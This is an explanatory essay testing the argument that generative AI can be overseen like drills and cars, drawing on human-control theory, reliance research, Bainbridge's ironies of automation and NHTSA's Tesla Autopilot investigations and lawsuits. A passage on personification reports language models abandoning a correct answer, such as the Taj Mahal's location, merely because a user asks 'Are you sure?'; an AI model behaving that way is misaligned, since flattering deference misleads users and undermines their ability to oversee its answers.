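# Can people oversee AI systems they do not understand? The comparison with drills, cars and other tools

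## The argument that AI is a tool like any other, and how to test it

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, music or computer code on request. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which developers train on large amounts of text to produce text. Neither the users nor the developers of these systems can follow in detail how a request turns into an answer. Governments and companies still count on people to catch the mistakes. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu's *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about 50 research papers, describes human oversight as important for limiting harm, in both policy and practice. Oversight means being able to notice that a system is going wrong and to correct it, stop it or discard its result in time. People disagree about whether anyone can do that for a system they do not understand.

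People already oversee many machines whose workings they can't explain. Few owners of power drills know how the motor turns current into rotation, and most drivers couldn't describe what happens in a gearbox. Some conclude, in what we will call the tool argument, that people can also oversee generative AI without understanding how it works.

The argument's best-known slogan comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In June 2023 he told students at Keio University in Tokyo that the technology was a new tool in education, "sort of like a calculator for words" (The Japan Times, 2023). A month earlier he had told the US Senate that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, was "a tool, not a creature", and that people had a great deal of control over it. He acknowledged that the two are easy to confuse, according to GeekWire. The same day, he told reporters that people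 should not "anthropomorphize" AI, according to *Anti-'Terminator'* (Colton and Murray, 2023).

Simone Baratella, a researcher in multimodal AI, makes a more careful case in Eurac Research's *Is Generative AI Just a Very Smart Hammer?* Baratella regards AI as nothing more than a tool, like a hammer or a pen, but most of the essay is about the user, who needs a clear idea of the result and of every step towards it. Baratella says a skilled professional using a model works faster and keeps up the quality, while a random person using the same model produces nothing comparable. On this version of the tool view, users don't need to understand how the model works, but they should understand the work they use it for.

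### The argument in premises

The argument that AI is a tool like any other depends on a distinction between two kinds of knowledge. Knowledge of mechanism is knowing how a device produces its result. Operating knowledge is knowing what the device does, how to work it and when it fails. Examples of operating knowledge include knowing that a drill bit wanders on smooth metal and that a car takes longer to stop on a wet road.

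1. People use drills, cars and cameras safely, though few of them have knowledge of mechanism.
2. Operating knowledge is what makes this use safe, and it is enough.
3. People can acquire operating knowledge of generative AI as they do with other devices, by instruction and practice.
4. A person with operating knowledge notices when the device goes wrong, early enough to correct it, stop it or discard the result.
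5. So people can oversee generative AI without knowledge of mechanism.

*An Agent or a Tool?* (Holtgrave, 2025), an essay on AI in the arts, provides the most thorough philosophical support for premises 2 and 3. Holtgrave imagines a painter who buys a robot that paints to order. The robot draws a single line as intended but often fails badly at a whole picture. Over time the painter learns to give finer commands and to anticipate their results, until the robot is an instrument like a brush and a bad passage in the painting is the painter's own mistake. A bystander without this practical knowledge still sees a machine acting on its own.

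Holtgrave then answers two objections. The first is that AI is a black box. He replies that a photographer doesn't need to know the physics inside a camera, because experimenting is enough to learn what the camera can and cannot do. The second is that AI systems give different outputs for the same input. He replies that the user can know that chance is involved. Someone who throws dice intends a random outcome and is still the only agent involved.

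These are good answers to Holtgrave's question of whether an AI system counts as an agent when someone makes a picture with it, but they apply less well to safety. The painter wants a certain picture and can see whether the robot has painted it. People can also see when a photograph is overexposed or what number a die has landed on. They can learn from practice in these cases because each failure gives them feedback. Someone who asks a chatbot a factual question because they do not know the answer gets no such feedback from reading the reply.

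### Three differences and the premises they attack

Opponents of the tool argument point to three ways generative AI differs from a drill: its workings are opaque, people easily mistake it for a person, and its errors look like correct answers.

Opacity threatens premise 2. The drill's owner does not know how it works, but the manufacturer's engineers do, and much of the owner's operating knowledge (the speed settings, the load limits, the warnings in the manual) comes from them. Operating knowledge may be enough only because it draws on someone else's knowledge of the mechanism. If a system is also opaque to its makers, which philosophers discuss as epistemic opacity, users can rely only on practice.

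Practice with a system can mislead users about how it works. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) retell the case of an image classifier that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and made no mistakes on new ones. It relied on the snow in the background, which most of the wolf pictures had and the husky pictures did not. A user who had practised on such photographs would have concluded that the system recognised wolves, and would have kept believing it until the system mistook a husky in snow for a wolf. Holtgrave replies that research on explaining AI systems may eventually make them understandable, though he concedes that this hope is as speculative as the opposite view. That is fair, but a person deciding today whether to trust an answer cannot use an explanation that does not yet exist.

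Personification means treating a system as a person with knowledge, intentions or feelings. It undermines premise 3, because a user who expects a chatbot to behave like a person will learn the wrong rules for operating it. A well-informed person who withdraws an answer when asked "Are you sure?" usually has a reason. Passi and colleagues note that language models often output an apology and change a correct answer merely because the user has challenged it. In their example, a model first gives the correct location of the Taj Mahal, then changes it to Australia after one such question. A user who thinks the model has reconsidered has misunderstood how it behaves, and more conversation of the same kind will not necessarily correct the misunderstanding.

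Premise 4 is challenged by plausible errors, which are wrong outputs with the form, fluency and confidence of right ones. An article from The Conversation, republished as Startup Daily's *A simple ‘words calculator’?*, uses Altman's own comparison to argue against him. A calculator returns 111 for 888 ÷ 8 every time, and it does not guess or fabricate legal cases as language models can. Passi and colleagues help explain why readers miss fabrications. Readers often treat an output's fluency, length and speed as signs of accuracy, and a language model's wrong answers have those qualities too.

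The calculator is a less reassuring comparison than either side supposes, because people can miss large errors even when they use simple tools. Inframethodology's *Calculators, Screwdrivers, and Other Tools*, a blog post on teaching writing, repeats stories from teachers of quantitative methods whose students do a calculation in a spreadsheet and do not notice that the result is off by three orders of magnitude, or negative when it should be positive. The stories are second-hand but easy to believe, and a spreadsheet is neither opaque nor humanlike. Whether an error seems plausible depends partly on who is reading. The post's remedy is to have students estimate results without the machine, so that they have a realistic sense of what they are calculating. This supports Baratella's demand that the user know the work, but it also means that the tool argument applies to fewer cases, since many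 people use chatbots for the very work they do not know.

### Whether "tool" is the right word

In *Just a metatool?*, Jon Dron, a professor of computing and education at Athabasca University in Canada, argues that generative AI systems are not tools at all. He defines a tool roughly as an object that an agent uses to act on something else for a purpose. A dish sponge is a tool because the person does the washing, whereas a dishwasher is an appliance because the person only loads it and the machine does the rest. Similarly, a shepherd's commands, treats and training methods are tools, but the sheepdog is not. By the same reasoning, the prompt a user types is a tool, and the model is what the user acts on with it. Since the model also uses tools, such as programming languages and web crawlers, Dron suggests calling it a "metatool". He worries that people who think of the model as a tool overrate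 their own part in the result and expect it to be more predictable than it is.

The education writer Stephen Downes finds the definition not quite right (he asks whether elephants are intelligent agents, and whether pen and paper together are not a tool) but good enough for Dron's purpose. However, the definition settles less than it may seem to, because people oversee dishwashers without knowing how they work, and shepherds oversee dogs without knowing canine neurology. The useful part of Dron's argument is about where oversight happens. Someone drilling a hole guides the bit throughout and can ease off at any moment, while someone running a dishwasher checks the plates afterwards. If the model does the work, the user oversees it largely by inspecting the result, so oversight depends on whether inspection can find the faults, as it easily can with dried egg on a plate.

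*When Discourse Stalls*, a paper by design researchers van der Maden, van der Burg and colleagues (2025), classes "AI is just a tool" as a "semantic stopsign", a phrase that ends inquiry by making a question feel settled. The paper draws on two workshops, with 16 and 23 participants, and on interviews with five senior designers. In its illustration, a studio director dismisses concerns by comparing the move to AI with a switch from Photoshop to Figma, two ordinary design programs. Months later, the studio's distinctive style has faded into the polished look that its image generator tends to produce.

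Van der Maden and colleagues grant that the phrase is partly true, since these systems do work within technical limits and serve tasks in a workflow, and they think this is why it reassures people. But they argue that it obscures a difference between Photoshop, which constrains how designers work, and an image generator, which also supplies the material they work with. The studio example is an illustration and doesn't measure how often this happens. Still, it describes a slow drift in which no single image is wrong, which is a kind of failure that premise 4 does not allow for.

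Michael Sacasas, in *Your AI Is Not a Tool*, goes further and argues that AI is an environment, which nobody can pick up and put down. He thinks careful use gives little protection because the environment changes the user's judgment. If he is right, the tool argument would fail even for people who know how to operate AI, because the judgment they need to oversee it would deteriorate. His evidence is thin, as he partly admits. It is mostly a lunch conversation with a computer scientist and a reader's claim that, at a company of 600,000 people, the teams using AI most carefully are losing the ability to tell a good option from a safe one.

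Calling AI a tool also puts moral responsibility squarely on the user, according to Times Higher Education's *Generative AI is not just a tool for learning*, so that every failure counts as misuse. Holtgrave's painter accepts the blame for a bad line. But the painter had time to become familiar with the robot and could see each failure on the canvas. Blaming users is reasonable only if they could know what they were dealing with, or could rely on someone who could.

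### Who has to understand

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven worked on this problem for autonomous weapons. Many states and campaigners had agreed that humans must keep "meaningful human control", but nobody had a detailed theory of what the phrase meant. The two argue that a person can be "in the loop" without having such control. For example, someone whose whole task is to press a button by reflex when a light comes on has neither the information nor the options to control anything that matters.

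They propose two necessary conditions. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. The classifier that looked for snow did not do this. Under the tracing condition, at least one person among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, (a) what the system can do and what effects its use may have, and (b) that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards that person because of those effects.

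Much of this supports the tool argument. Clause (a) concerns capabilities and effects, which is closer to operating knowledge than to knowledge of mechanism. The person who understands also does not have to be the user. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss the pilot of an aircraft with an automatic collision avoidance system, who depends on engineers, inspectors and mechanics and could not repeat their work. The pilot has a duty to check the working environment, or have others check it, before relying on it. If the pilot has done so and the system still fails through no fault of theirs, responsibility traces back to people further up the chain. The designers have a duty to build the system so that users can make such checks without undue difficulty.

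The condition requires one person to satisfy (a) and (b) at the same time. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits well but feel no responsibility for its use because they assume the commanders will decide. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. Then nobody meets the condition, even though nobody has acted in bad faith and all the necessary knowledge exists somewhere. The same problem can arise with a general-purpose chatbot. Its developer may know how it scores on tests, but not that a particular user is about to file a tax return based on one reply. The user is responsible for the return but may not know how often the chatbot gets tax questions wrong.

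Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, adapts the two conditions to people who write, draw or compose with generative AI. They need to interpret, evaluate and reject outputs and redirect the system, but they need not understand backpropagation, the procedure that adjusts a network's internal numbers during training. Redirecting is the doubtful requirement, because a user can often correct the system only by typing another request, its response to corrections is unstable, and the rejected style may well return. Discarding a bad output is the overseer's most dependable option, but the overseer must first notice that the output is bad.

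### Measuring whether people notice

Researchers study whether users notice a system's errors by measuring appropriate reliance, which means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Passi and colleagues break it into two rates: the share of right outputs that users accept, and the share of wrong outputs that users reject, counting a rejection only when the user's own first answer was right and the user stuck to it. Accepting wrong outputs is overreliance.

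An invented example shows why one rate is not enough. A system gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and a user deals with them like this:

| | User accepts | User rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Answer is wrong | 14 | 6 | 20 |

The user accepts 95% of the 80 right answers and rejects 30% of the 20 wrong ones, so 76 + 6 = 82 of the 100 decisions are appropriate. A user who accepted every answer without reading it would make 80 appropriate decisions. Reading the answers therefore adds only two appropriate decisions per hundred, and the user still accepts 14 of the 20 wrong answers.

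If the system improves to 95 right answers in 100 while the user's two rates stay the same, the user makes about 92 appropriate decisions, and a person who accepts everything makes 95. Once the system is right more than about 86% of the time, this user rejects more right answers than wrong ones, so by this count their scrutiny does more harm than good. A person can therefore get a high overall score with almost no oversight. The count also treats all mistakes as equal, although wrongly rejecting a sentence rarely does as much harm as wrongly accepting a dose.

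Users also do not know, when they decide, which row of the table they are in. Passi and colleagues therefore prefer a standard from the researchers Fok and Weld, under which users should rely on the system when there is reason to expect it to do better than they would. If a person is right 60% of the time and the system 99.999% of the time, a person who is uncertain should follow the system, and that is still the right decision on the rare occasion when the system is wrong. The standard is sensible, but users can apply it only if they know how accurate the system is on the task at hand.

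### When a check is worth making

Between accepting and rejecting lies verification, which means checking an output against something other than the system that produced it. Asking the chatbot whether it is sure does not count. Verification takes time, and nobody verifies everything. A simple comparison of expected costs gives the rule for when it pays:

error probability × chance that the check finds the error × loss > cost of the check

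Suppose that 5% of answers are wrong, that a check finds an error four times out of five, that an undetected error costs $500 and that a check costs $10 of the user's time. Then 0.05 × 0.8 × $500 = $20, which is more than $10, so the user should check. If only 2% of answers are wrong, the product is $8, and checking costs more than it saves. (The rule assumes that finding an error averts the whole loss.)

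With these figures, the decision changes at an error probability of 2.5%, so the user has to know whether the system is wrong more or less often than once in 40 answers. Experience is a poor guide to such a low error rate, because a system that is wrong 5% of the time will still give 50 right answers in a row about once in 13 attempts. And a user who reads the answers without checking them will count every plausible error as a success.

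The chance that a check finds the error is just as hard to estimate, and it depends on the user. For someone who would catch only one error in five, the first calculation gives $5, so under the rule their checks are not worth the cost. The answers are not thereby safe to accept, and the sensible course may be to ask somebody else or not to use the system. A user who cannot estimate the first two numbers cannot apply the rule. These estimates are a form of operating knowledge, so premise 3 of the tool argument has to cover them.

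The effort a check takes is easier to know, and designers can change it. Passi and colleagues borrow another example from Fok and Weld, in which a system must determine whether a maze has a path from entrance to exit. If the system outputs only "yes", the user must solve the maze to verify the answer. If it also draws the path, the user can verify the answer at a glance, without knowing how the system found it.

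Four questions, then, decide how far the comparison with drills and cars holds for a given device.

1. What does the user know, both about operating the device and about the work it is doing?
2. Do its errors show, and do they show before they cause harm?
3. Who else has tested it, and who answers for it when it fails?
4. What does a check cost the user, in time, money or skill?

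## The drill, the car and the car that steers itself

### How little users know

Most people think they know how everyday devices work until they have to explain one. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments from 2002 in which the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil showed this. After learning to use a 7-point scale, participants rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, their ratings were lower than at the start.

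Psychologists call this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. Rozenblit and Keil found less of it for facts such as national capitals, for film plots and for procedures such as cooking pasta. People seem to judge their ability to do something better than their ability to explain it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that they confuse the two, partly because English uses the same words for both. Someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker wants instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, people may also mistake information they could easily get from a search engine or an AI for their own knowledge.

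This mostly favors the tool argument. People most overestimate their knowledge of mechanism, which they don't need if the argument is right. An owner who wrongly believes he could explain a drill's motor can still use the drill just as well. The illusion becomes dangerous when he acts on it, for instance by opening the casing to repair the motor himself.

### What kind of knowledge helps

Knowing how a device works may still help people operate it. *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (Kieras and Bovair, 1983) tested this with 40 people and a control panel with switches, buttons and lights. The task was to make one of the lights flash. Half the participants first learned a story in which the panel fired the phasers, or energy weapons, of the starship Enterprise from *Star Trek*. A diagram showed them how energy flowed from the ship's power supply through a booster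 and one of two accumulators to the phasers, and which lights belonged to which parts. The other half learned by rote only which controls to operate. Both groups then had the same training in ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions.

The story group learned a procedure in 194 seconds on average, compared with 270 for the rote group. In three later tests, the last of them after a week, the story group used a correct procedure in 80% of trials and the rote group in 67%. The story group also carried out the procedures faster and was much better at spotting unnecessary steps. In the final test, it took available shortcuts 48% of the time, compared with 16% for the rote group.

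Participants spent 1,141 seconds on average learning the story but saved only about 760 seconds of training, so someone who only wanted to get the panel working would have finished sooner by learning by rote.

After a week, both groups could operate a working panel but were much less accurate when something was broken. In normal operation, the rote group was right about 91% of the time and the group that had learned the story about 98%. Across the eight malfunctions, the averages were about 51% and 59%. In one malfunction, an indicator showed that the main accumulator was fine, so the phasers had to be defective. Nine in ten rote participants tried the other accumulator anyway, as did eight in ten of those who had learned the story. The story also led to some mistakes, because people who knew it were more likely to conclude, without pressing the button, that the panel could not work.

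The story they had learned was fictional. A laboratory computer controlled the lights, and nobody learned anything about it. The story helped because its parts depended on one another the way the panel's switches and lights did, so participants could work out what to do next. In a second experiment, Kieras and Bovair had people work out the procedures on their own while thinking aloud. Those who knew the story needed almost the minimum time. The others found similarly correct procedures by trial and error, with much more effort.

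Kieras and Bovair conclude that a model of a device helps only if users can infer from it how to operate the device, and that a very superficial model can do this. In *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, Kieras reports from later work that general principles and the system's overall function were not important. The most useful knowledge is therefore a rough idea of which part depends on which. A driver who knows that a petrol engine also powers the brake assistance will expect the pedal to go hard if the engine stalls, and will press harder. Comparable knowledge about a chatbot would be whether a reply draws on a web search or only on what the model retained from training.

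This qualifies premise 2 of the tool argument but doesn't refute it. People can operate a device by rote while it works, but they do better with a rough idea of its structure, and even then they handle faults badly. Drills and cars are safe despite this because their users rarely have to diagnose a fault alone.

### What stands in for understanding

With a drill, most of the protection comes from the device itself. The user can see the bit, hear the motor strain and stop it by releasing the trigger. A hole in the wrong place is usually obvious when it is a millimetre deep. The drill behaves the same way from day to day, so users can build on what they learn through practice. Because it does little except make holes and drive screws, a manual can list most of the ways it goes wrong.

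A car is faster and heavier than a drill, and it endangers people who never agreed to the risk, but a driver at the wheel gets feedback nearly as good as a drill user's. If the driver steers badly, the car drifts towards the line within a second or so, and the driver corrects it by steering as usual. The car's behaviour changes with load, wear and weather, mostly in ways a driver can feel. But drivers can't feel whether an airbag will inflate, and they can't reasonably test it. For such things they rely largely on other people's work, which takes four forms.

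Product standards specify some of what a car must do. US Standard 135 requires that "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control", so a driver who has learned on one car can find the brake in another. US manufacturers certify their own cars, and the regulator checks afterwards (Primary Ignition, *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand*, 2026). Under Europe's type-approval system, an authority must approve a model before its maker can sell it.

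Licensing tests the driver. In Great Britain, a candidate must read a number plate from 20 metres before the driving test can go ahead. This ensures that drivers can see the feedback they need to drive.

Recalls deal with faults that emerge after the sale. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify the owners and provide a free remedy. In one case reported by Quartz (2026), owners of Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars complained that the steering had become unexpectedly heavy. The regulator investigated, and Tesla recalled about 376,000 cars for a software fix to address voltage irregularities and stress on circuit-board components. The drivers needed to notice the heavy steering and have somewhere to report it, but they did not need to know that it had a circuit board.

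Liability gives manufacturers a financial reason to find faults before their customers do. Courts can award compensation for the harm and, in serious cases, punitive damages. Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensation, according to iFeng's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

With all this in place, the driver's share of the oversight is small. Drivers only have to watch the road and react, which anyone steering has to do anyway.

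### When the driver only watches

Tesla's Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which keeps a set speed and a distance from the car in front, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Together they form a Level 2 system, which steers, accelerates and brakes under the driver's constant supervision. The driver is still responsible and must take over whenever the system can't handle a situation. The same obligation applies to Full Self-Driving, a separate and more capable Tesla product.

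The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the trouble with this arrangement in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), long before such cars existed. She wrote about chemical plants and similar processes, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable. They then leave the operator to do whatever they could not automate, watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

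Bainbridge argues that operators are badly placed both to monitor an automated process and to take over when it fails. Experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Manual skills also deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent months watching may have only a beginner's skill when they take over. Taking over demands more skill than normal operation because something has already gone wrong. Operators also need to know the current state of the process, which takes time to learn. In manually controlled plants, they would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

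An alarm does not remove the problem, because somebody must notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not remove it either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The better the automation, the less practice the operator gets, so the most successful systems may need the most operator training. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of three fields, found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

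The half-hour limit does not carry over directly to cars. A road is more interesting to watch than a dial that never moves, so studies of dials don't show how long a driver stays alert on a motorway. But cars are harder in another respect, because drivers often have only a few seconds to respond. Bainbridge thought a person could take over a slow process after several minutes of working out what was happening. For failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning, she wanted a reliable automatic response. She thought the process should not be built if engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

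People who see a system do well stop checking it closely, which researchers call automation complacency. Personal experience encourages this. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the car needs the driver to take over once in 1,000 hours of driving, and that the driver looks away at random for a tenth of the time. The driver will be looking away when needed about once in 10,000 hours. Somebody who drives 300 hours a year would face this about once in 33 years, and would probably conclude long before then that looking away is safe. In a fleet of a million such cars, it would happen about 30,000 times a year, but only the manufacturer or a regulator can see the fleet's record.

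### What the regulator found

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began to examine that record in August 2021. It had received reports of 11 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot ran into emergency scenes marked by lights, flares or cones, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). By the time NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes. It set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash was otherwise unrelated.

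The closing summary of NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the remaining 467 crashes into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 145, the car left the road on a slippery surface. In 111, it left the road after the driver accidentally switched off Autosteer. All 13 fatal crashes, which killed 14 people, were frontal collisions.

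For 109 of the frontal collisions, investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver before the impact. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the distribution:

| Hazard visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

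More than half of these drivers had at least five seconds. In a larger set of 135 incidents, 82% of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash, and 78% did not steer or steered equally late. In a fatal crash in Virginia in July 2023, a Model Y hit the side of a tractor-trailer at highway speed as the truck turned across its path. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time.

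These percentages cover only crashes, so they don't measure how often Autopilot drivers are inattentive. A driver who looked up and braked in time does not appear in the data. In the crashes, where supervision failed, the hazards were mostly in plain view, and seeing them required no knowledge of cameras, software or neural networks.

NHTSA blamed Tesla's design as well as the drivers. It found that the drivers had crashed "despite fulfilling Tesla's pre-recall driver engagement monitoring criteria", which means they had passed the car's own checks. It also compared Autopilot with similar systems from other manufacturers and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that was easy to switch on and did a great deal. When a driver turned the wheel, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off, which discouraged drivers from taking part in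 the driving. Other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and resumed lane-keeping afterwards.

It also made it easier to lose track of who was steering. A driver could nudge the wheel hard enough to cancel Autosteer but not cruise control, and then expect the car to steer itself around the next bend. NHTSA studied 55 such crashes in detail, and 43 of them came less than five seconds after the override. Engineers call this mistake mode confusion. It is a failure of operating knowledge, because the driver did not know what the device was doing at that moment.

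### The recall and the open investigations

On December 12, 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, covering every US model it had built with Autopilot. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but agreed to the recall, Digital Trends reports. A software update made the visual warnings more prominent, simplified switching Autosteer on and off, and added checks on the driver. It could also suspend Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

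It is unclear whether the update works. On the day NHTSA closed its investigation, it opened a query into the recall. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in updated cars and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. When NHTSA tested cars with the cabin camera obscured, it found no difference between updated cars and others in how the sequence of warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). Little can be inferred about the crash rate from 20 crashes among two million cars, so the test result is the more troubling evidence. A timeline Digital Trends published in October 2026 lists the query's opening in April 2024 but no outcome.

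In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded an investigation of Full Self-Driving that covers about 3.2 million cars, after nine crashes, one of them fatal. Strong, in *NHTSA Escalates Investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving-Related Crashes*, quotes the agency's aim of assessing whether the system can detect when its view is poor and "alert the driver with sufficient time to respond". Findings about Autopilot do not automatically apply to Full Self-Driving, but both products depend on a driver who is ready to take over.

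Since 2024 Tesla has relied mainly on a cabin camera that tracks the driver's face and eyes. According to the owner's manual, this monitoring does not work when the driver wears sunglasses or a hat that hides the eyes, when the light is poor or when something covers the camera. The car now checks whether the driver is supervising it, so Bainbridge's question about who notices when the alarm fails has become practical. On October 13, 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, but investigators had not confirmed from the car's data that the system was active. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths from partly redacted federal records. The redactions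 matter because a recall can make up for the driver's lack of understanding only if somebody can learn from the crashes.

### The verdict and the name

The best-known court case concerns a crash on April 25, 2019, in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour and struck a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

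In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 a federal judge refused to overturn the verdict, as Ta Nea's *Kαμπάνα σε Tesla* (2026) reported, and Tesla has appealed. Three state attorneys general have asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or at least apply Florida's limit on punitive damages, which is three times the compensation. If the limit is based on Tesla's $43 million share, the punitive damages would fall to about $129 million.

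The appeal is about who is responsible for a driver's inattention. Tesla blames McGee's recklessness, not a defect in the car (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The Benavides estate and Angulo reply that the jury heard enough evidence to find that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects contributed to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The court had not ruled when Tesla made its case in November 2026.

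Both sides have a point. No driver needs an explanation of Autopilot to know that looking for a phone at 62 miles per hour is dangerous. But McGee would hardly have stopped watching the road for so long if he had had to steer, and a manufacturer can foresee that drivers will do so when the car steers itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give designers a duty to build systems that users can check without undue difficulty, and that duty arguably extends to keeping those users awake and watching.

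California's dispute with Tesla is about what the company told buyers. In December 2025 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted a judge's finding that "Autopilot" is a misleading name for a driver-assistance system and that using it violates state law. The department gave Tesla 60 days to act, according to the DMV statement in SCVNews' *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension After Administrative Case* (2026). Tesla stopped using the name in its California marketing, which avoided a 30-day suspension of its dealer licence. It had already renamed its other system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

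Tesla also sued in February 2026 to reverse the ruling. It argues that nobody could buy or use the features "without seeing clear and repeated statements that they do not make the vehicle autonomous", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026). This is a serious argument, since a plain warning should count for more than a product name. But Tesla's website had also described a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". NHTSA noted that other manufacturers use words such as "assist" or "team", which suggest that the driver is still taking part. In October 2026, an appeals court decertified the class in a separate lawsuit over Full Self-Driving advertising, finding no proof that all the buyers had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla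 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*.

The argument over the name can distract from a harder problem. Even drivers who had read the warnings, believed them and could recite Autopilot's limits would find it hard to stay attentive through hundreds of uneventful hours. These drivers would have good operating knowledge, so premise 4 of the tool argument, that a person with operating knowledge notices in time, can fail even when premises 2 and 3 are true.

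### What driver assistance does well

Tesla has long claimed that Autopilot is safer than ordinary human driving, though The Daily Upside notes that critics call this dubious. If Tesla is right, drivers who supervise Autopilot poorly might still be safer overall than drivers who do everything themselves. The crash counts above cannot refute Tesla's claim because they lack a comparable count of miles driven.

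Tesla's own statistics can't establish it either. The company receives crash data mostly when an airbag or similar device has deployed, and NHTSA found that only 18% of police-reported crashes in 2021 involved airbag deployment. Tesla usually counts crashes this way whether or not Autopilot is on, so the figures with and without Autopilot cover the same kind of crash. Comparing them would still mislead if drivers use Autopilot mainly on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile anyway. Comparing Tesla's count with all police-reported crashes would make Teslas look much safer than they are.

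The evidence is better for some other equipment in the same cars. In its first review of crashes at emergency scenes, NHTSA found that collision warnings had sounded in most of them and that automatic emergency braking had intervened in about half, according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. agency upgrades Tesla Autopilot safety probe, step before possible recall*. On average, Autopilot had disengaged less than a second before impact, too late for anybody to take over. The review covered only crashes, so it leaves out the collisions that braking prevented and understates the value of braking by an unknown amount.

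Emergency braking also divides the work differently. The person drives, and the machine monitors for the person's failures. If the machine misses a hazard, the driver is no worse off than in a car without it, unless the driver has come to rely on it. With Autopilot, the person does the monitoring, the part Bainbridge thought people do worst.

### Does the car support the argument only while the driver drives?

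Cars can automate some tasks and still support the tool argument. Automatic gearboxes and ordinary cruise control take over tasks that many drivers once did themselves. Drivers manage both without knowing how they work, because steering still keeps their eyes on the road. The comparison weakens when automation takes over the activity that kept the driver looking.

Even then, design makes a difference. The systems that stay on when drivers steer keep them involved in a way that Autopilot did not, and NHTSA criticised Tesla's combination of design choices, not driver assistance as such. But NHTSA did not show that competitors' drivers were attentive, and it warned that simply comparing crash counts is unreliable because manufacturers collect crash reports differently. We therefore have good reason to think that better design helps, but no good measure of how much.

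Regulators and courts also continue to protect people when the driver only watches, but they work slowly. The recall came 28 months after NHTSA began investigating Autopilot, and the Benavides case is still open more than seven years after the crash. Regulators and courts can improve the next version of the system or compensate the victims of the last one, but they can't act in the five seconds a driver has to notice a truck.

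So the car supports the tool argument while the driver is doing enough of the driving to notice errors as they happen. When the driver does less than that, safety depends much more on the system's reliability and on other people's tests of it. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in ten US cities, the Los Angeles Times reports. If the cars are good enough, passengers will arrive safely without knowledge of mechanism or operating knowledge. But they do not oversee the cars, so their safe arrival is no evidence that people can oversee what they do not understand.

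## Medicines whose workings are unknown

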